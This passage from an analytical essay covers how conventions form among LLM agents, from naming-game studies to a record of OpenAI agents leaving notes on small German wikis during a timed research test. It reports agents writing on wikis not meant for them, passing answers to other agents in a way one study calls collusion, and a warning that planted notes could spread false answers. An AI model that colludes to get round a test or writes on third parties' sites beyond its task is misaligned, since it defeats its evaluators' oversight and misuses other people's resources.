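| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

Similar experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%. The Claude groups came close to this, but the Llama groups varied widely. Llama 3.1 groups that started with Q abandoned it even with no committed agents. These numbers are approximate because the researchers ran each test only ten times, or three times for Llama 3.

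The share of committed agents needed to change a group's convention depends on which two conventions are competing. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, calculated this share for every pair among eight words for emotions, using equations that describe very large groups. For one pair, 3% of the agents could move a group running a DeepSeek model from the first word to the second, but moving it back took more than 63%. Committed agents could sometimes make a hard change easier by first moving the group to a third word, but fewer than 10% of these indirect routes reduced the total number of committed agents needed.

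### Did the agents already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may just have recognised the naming game. Research on coordination games is probably in the models' training data, so the agents could be reproducing how players in those studies behave. This resembles the role-play reading, except that the agents would be imitating academic papers instead of science fiction. When Barrie and Törnberg described the rules to 14 models, most identified a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match is to repeat the same choice.

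*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) responds that the models were describing two players who stick to their first match. In a group, different pairs would have stuck to different letters, and the group would never have agreed. When the researchers asked models whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population, every answer was one opponent. And if agents were following a script of keeping a successful letter, a few committed agents should not have been able to make a whole group abandon one.

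The reply is convincing about which letter wins, since nothing in the research literature favours M over Q. Knowledge of the game may still explain why the agents matched so quickly. But the result would be a convention even then, just as keeping right is a convention even among drivers who have studied game theory.

The scoring is a bigger obstacle to applying the result to Moltbook. Agents in the naming game were told to maximise their score and earned points for every match, whereas Moltbook has no scoring rule that rewards agents for saying "molt".

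### Neighbours, memory and expectations

In most real settings, agents meet some agents more than others. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the naming game with 16 agents that could each play with only three neighbours. They tried eight networks and let agents remember their last two, five or ten games. Four of the networks connected any two agents in a few links. The other four had longer paths between agents and were more tightly clustered or more centralised.

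Neighbours soon matched most of the time, but the group as a whole often kept several letters. The clustered networks kept more letters than the others, and longer memory increased the number in both kinds of network.

Longer memory made clustered networks settle faster and the others settle more slowly. Clustered networks took about 190 rounds when agents remembered ten games and 926 when they remembered two, while the others took 615 and 419. Within a cluster, a long record fills up with the same local letter, so neighbours settle quickly, though often on a different letter from the next cluster. In a more open network, a long record may be full of letters that other agents have already dropped.

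Mehdizadeh and Hilbert then asked whether agents were acting on expectations about their partners or repeating whatever had earned points. To model expectations, they gave each letter the value

100b − 50(1 − b) = 150b − 50

where b is the share of remembered games in which the partner chose that letter. To model rewards, they used the average points the agent had earned with it.

Suppose an agent remembers five games. It matched on Q twice, then played R three times against partners who chose M. Its average reward is 100 for Q and −50 for R, and M counts as 0 because the agent has never tried it. An agent guided by rewards therefore plays Q. An agent guided by expectations plays M, because three of its five partners chose M and two chose Q. That makes b 0.6 for M and 0.4 for Q, which gives values of 40 and 10. The expectation rule predicted the agents' choices better at all three memory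 lengths.

We would expect this of agents that follow a convention in Lewis's sense, but it does not rule out copying. Since 150b − 50 rises with b, the rule always picks the letter that partners have used most, which is also the letter an agent would choose by copying the majority. The instructions also told agents to work out which letter was most likely to succeed, which may have encouraged them to form expectations.

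### Notes on a public wiki

We can look for copying in a record from outside the laboratory, where nobody awarded points for matching. In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents taking a timed research test left notes for one another on a few small German-language wikis not meant for them, with nearly all the notes on one wiki. OpenAI has acknowledged the activity on the German wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), but much of what volunteers have reported finding on other sites is unconfirmed.

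*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses the public record of these notes. (De Marzo and Garcia also worked on the study of Moltbook's activity through October.) In each test, an agent had to look up a number on a public statistics site and then answer variations of the same question, five or six in all. The questions usually came 10 to 90 minutes apart. An agent that had reached the fourth question could write down its earlier questions and answers, which helped another agent that was still on the second.

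Each agent stopped running after its last question and remembered nothing afterwards. The median time between a username's first and last edit was two hours. One group of agents could therefore pass a newly invented custom to the next only through public text.

The record includes the full text of each page after every edit, so researchers can reconstruct what a page contained when an agent edited it. Agents could also look at a feed of the latest edits across the wiki. De Marzo and colleagues focused on 1,201 usernames that had edited at least one page about the test questions. They left out accounts that only did other things, mainly posting links, but found much the same results when they included them.

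### Choosing a page

The wiki had no index, so an agent could start a new page, guess a page's name or pick one from the feed. Of the 1,201 usernames, 403 started a new page with their first edit about a test question and 798 added to an existing one. When agents wrote on an existing page for the first time, that page had appeared in the last 100 edits 89% of the time.

Agents chose pages roughly in proportion to each page's share of the feed. A page that took up a fifth of the last 100 edits was chosen about a fifth of the time, and the fitted line had a slope of 0.87, where 1 would mean exact proportion. A page's visibility in the feed mattered much more than its number of past authors. Among pages with similar numbers of past authors, those with ten lines in the feed were about eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as those with one line.

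De Marzo and colleagues reproduced this with a simple simulation. Each arriving agent starts a new page 26% of the time. Otherwise, it picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on that page. Its edit puts the page back at the top of the feed, where the next agent is more likely to pick it. In the simulation, 8.4% of pages attracted at least ten usernames, compared with 9.7% on the wiki.

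However, agents could have produced this pattern without copying, because many had the same task at the same time. Suppose a fifth of the agents active one afternoon had questions about OECD data and all went to the OECD page. That page would make up about a fifth of the feed, and about a fifth of the next agents to arrive would also choose it, even if every agent chose pages only by topic.

### Choosing a name

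Agents also had to choose a username, such as OpenAIResearchHelperMay08. They built 1,201 usernames from only 256 different pieces, which they used 4,128 times in total. The most common pieces were "Open", "AI" and "Agent".

Some of this similarity is easy to explain without copying. Agents running an OpenAI model on a research task might well call themselves OpenAI research agents. If a quarter of all agents did so independently, "Agent" would appear in about a quarter of the last 30 names and about a quarter of the next ones. A graph of new names against recent names would then look like proportional copying.

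Timing provides better evidence. In the researchers' fit, the last 30 names had a weight of 0.83 in predicting a new name, and the 30 before them only 0.19. If each piece had a constant popularity, the two sets should predict the new name about equally well. In a separate fit, names on the page where the agent first wrote had a weight of 0.64, compared with 0.37 for recent names in the feed.

The popular names also changed from day to day. "Watcher" was common on 17 June, and "Scout" and "OECD" were common on 20 June. De Marzo and colleagues think nothing distinguished these names except that somebody had used them first. That seems doubtful for "OECD". Some test questions came from the OECD, so the name's popularity may reflect which tasks were running that day.

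In a neutral copying model of the names, no option is better than another. Each newcomer builds a name from three pieces. For each piece, it has a 93% chance of copying at random from one of the last 30 names and a 7% chance of inventing a new piece. The model produced 252 different pieces, close to the wiki's 256, and its most popular piece appeared 477 times, compared with 432 on the wiki.

These two matches are weak evidence, because the researchers chose the 7% rate to fit those numbers. The first is almost automatic, since 7% of 1,201 × 3 pieces is about 252. The model also reproduced how often rarer pieces appeared, which is more impressive. Similar models fit the popularity of human first names.

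### Seventeen ways of writing

In the most informative part of the study, De Marzo and colleagues found 17 cases in which agents had two common ways of writing the same thing. They compared the form first used under each username with the forms already on the page.

| Type of convention | Number | Examples | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms coined on the wiki | 2 | "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round, "task clock" or "scaffold" | 0.94 |
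| Near-synonyms | 7 | "relay" or "bridge", "deadline" or "horizon" | 0.79 |
| Writing habits | 8 | "CONFIRMED" or "confirmed", "1,234" or "1234" | 0.86 |

The slopes measure how closely agents' choices followed the page. For the coined terms, raising the share of "R4" on the page by 10 percentage points raised its share among newcomers' choices by about 9 points.

In 348 first uses, most examples on the page had one form and most of the last 30 uses elsewhere in the feed had the other. The agent used the page's form 72% of the time. If agents had only been following a habit from training, they should not have favored the page's form. The result held separately for coined terms, near-synonyms and writing habits.

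Agents sometimes kept their own wording when they moved to a new page. When the form an agent had used earlier conflicted with most examples on the page, the agent switched to the page's form 77% of the time for near-synonyms, but only about half the time for coined terms and writing habits.

There are two other reasons for caution. The record shows what was on each page but not what the agent read, and an agent could change its username during a run. A name change could make copying look stronger as well as weaker, though De Marzo and colleagues say it can only have the second effect. For example, an agent that wrote "R4" on a page under one name and again under another would count as a newcomer copying the page.

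### The copying formula

De Marzo and colleagues summarise these choices with one formula. The probability that an agent writes form A is

P(A) = a + (1 − a − b)s

where s is the share of form A among the examples the agent can see. The number a is the probability that it writes A when it sees only B, and b is the probability that it writes B when it sees only A. These two numbers measure the agents' own habits. If both are zero, agents copy in exact proportion to what they see. If they add up to 1, the page has no effect.

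For terms coined on the wiki, a and b added up to 0.09 on average. If a is 0.05, b is 0.04, and 80% of the examples on a page use "R4", the probability that the next agent writes "R4" is 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.8, or about 78%. For writing habits, a and b added up to 0.28 on average. If both are 0.14, the same 80% share gives a probability of 0.14 + 0.72 × 0.8, or about 72%.

| Share of form A in view | Coined term (a = 0.05, b = 0.04) | Writing habit (a = b = 0.14) |
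|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 14% |
| 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 80% | 78% | 72% |
| 100% | 96% | 86% |

The formula's slope is 1 − a − b. For writing habits it averages 0.72, well below the 0.86 the researchers got when they combined all eight habits. Combining them probably exaggerates the copying. If agents nearly always capitalise one word and rarely capitalise another, both old and new posts will show that difference, which makes the combined slope steeper even when nobody copies. The two figures for coined terms, 0.91 and 0.94, are much closer together.

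When the researchers put this formula into their simulation of how agents choose pages, each page developed a fairly consistent style that differed from those of other pages. On the wiki, two uses of a convention were 19 percentage points more likely to agree if they came from the same page. The simulated difference was 15 points, so copying could account for most of the difference on the wiki. The clustered networks in the naming game also kept different local conventions, though there the researchers had fixed which agents could meet.

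### Why early writers matter

Early writers have a large influence because their notes make up most of what the next agents see. Suppose the first three uses on a page are all "R4". With the values above, the next agent has a 96% chance of writing "R4", and the next five agents have about an 82% chance of all doing so. If the first three uses had been "#4", the same five agents doing the same task would have had about a 77% chance of all writing "#4".

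Later writers have less effect on a page's mix of forms. One "#4" after three uses of "R4" reduces the share of "R4" to 75%, but after 99 uses, only to 99%. On a page with neither form, agents tend to follow the feed of latest edits. Anyone who writes during a quiet period can therefore influence a whole group of agents that arrives later, because their notes will still be in the feed.

The formula from De Marzo and colleagues suggests that an early advantage fades, although they write that whoever comes first sets the convention for everyone who comes later. If each group of arrivals sees only what the previous group wrote, the share of form A moves towards a/(a + b), and its distance from that value is multiplied by 1 − a − b with each group. Half of an early advantage is gone after about seven groups for the coined term and about two for the writing habit. But agents wrote on most pages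 only briefly, with a median of about an hour between the first and last edits, so an early advantage often had little time to fade.

The wiki's agents also had no experienced members to object. In the naming game, each agent's record was already full of the old letter when the committed agents arrived, but an agent new to the wiki knew its customs only from what it could read there.

De Marzo and colleagues warn that someone could use the same weakness to plant procedures or false answers. This is plausible, but their evidence covers only names, pages and wording. An agent may copy "R4" because it has no reason to prefer "#4", but still check a number it can look up. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment with shared notes, an agent read another's answer, recognised it as wrong and submitted its own.

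### What passed between the agents?

Terms that agents coined on the wiki in 2026 can't have come from the fiction in their training data. Agents mostly wrote "R4" where others had written "R4" and "#4" where others had written "#4", so they were picking up the form from each other's text. "R4" is an obvious abbreviation that an agent could invent independently, but independent invention does not explain why usage varied with what others had already written.

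Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, found "relay" in 2,868 of the record's 14,591 saved edits and labels from "R1" to "R5" in 3,058. These counts alone don't show that agents copied one another, since many could have chosen an ordinary English word like "relay" independently. Murtuza also looked at which usernames edited the same pages at about the same time. Edits by the same username clustered together more than chance would predict, but there was no such sign of coordination between different usernames. Because this test measures timing, it could easily miss agents that read one another's notes hours later.

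A usage can spread among agents by copying, without belief, agreement or enforcement. The copying formula contains only two habits and a share of visible examples, and agents whose behavior fits it need not care whether anyone else uses "R4". This is enough for a convention in Millikan's sense, but Lewis's definition also requires expectations about others.

How often the agents used each term gives some evidence about whether they had such expectations. As with the two restaurants, an agent that wants to use the most widely understood term should almost always write "R4" if 80% of the examples do. An agent that copies one example at random will write it 80% of the time. The wiki's agents were much closer to the second pattern.

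This is evidence against deliberate coordination but doesn't rule it out. The group would show the same proportional pattern if each agent read only one earlier note and deliberately used the same term so that the note author's other readers would understand. Researchers could distinguish copying from coordination by controlling exactly what each agent reads, or by telling it which term readers now understand, as the notice in the "tided" trial did.

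### Shared words and mutual help

Shared wording made the notes easier to use, but the copying models do not explain why agents wrote notes for one another. The models start with agents that are already writing and predict where they will write, under what name and in which words. An agent that has answered its fourth question gains nothing directly by posting the answer for agents still on their second. According to Murtuza's summary of the investigators' account, at least one agent gave up some of its own performance to pass information to another that had fallen behind.

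This help had effects outside any story, since an agent could use it to prepare for a question before receiving it. But an agent might have helped because training had made it helpful, which would be more like wearing a coat in Pittsburgh than following a social norm. It might also have seen a page full of answers and added its own. Or it might have thought that agents who use the notes ought to contribute, and that others expected it to.

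Only the last would be a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, and shared vocabulary is poor evidence for it, because even words for rules can spread without anyone enforcing the rules. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents on a message board in July 2026 shared words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" for managing common resources. The published evidence does not establish how consistently the agents obeyed these words or what happened to agents that disobeyed.

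Researchers could test for a norm of helping by giving fresh agents different versions of a page of answers. In one, earlier visitors have used the answers and added their own. In another, they have used the answers and left nothing, and a notice says that nobody expects contributions. If agents post their answers equally often either way, their help probably comes from training. If they post less in the second version, they may be following a norm or copying what they see. To distinguish between these, the researchers would also need to change the notice while keeping the examples the same.
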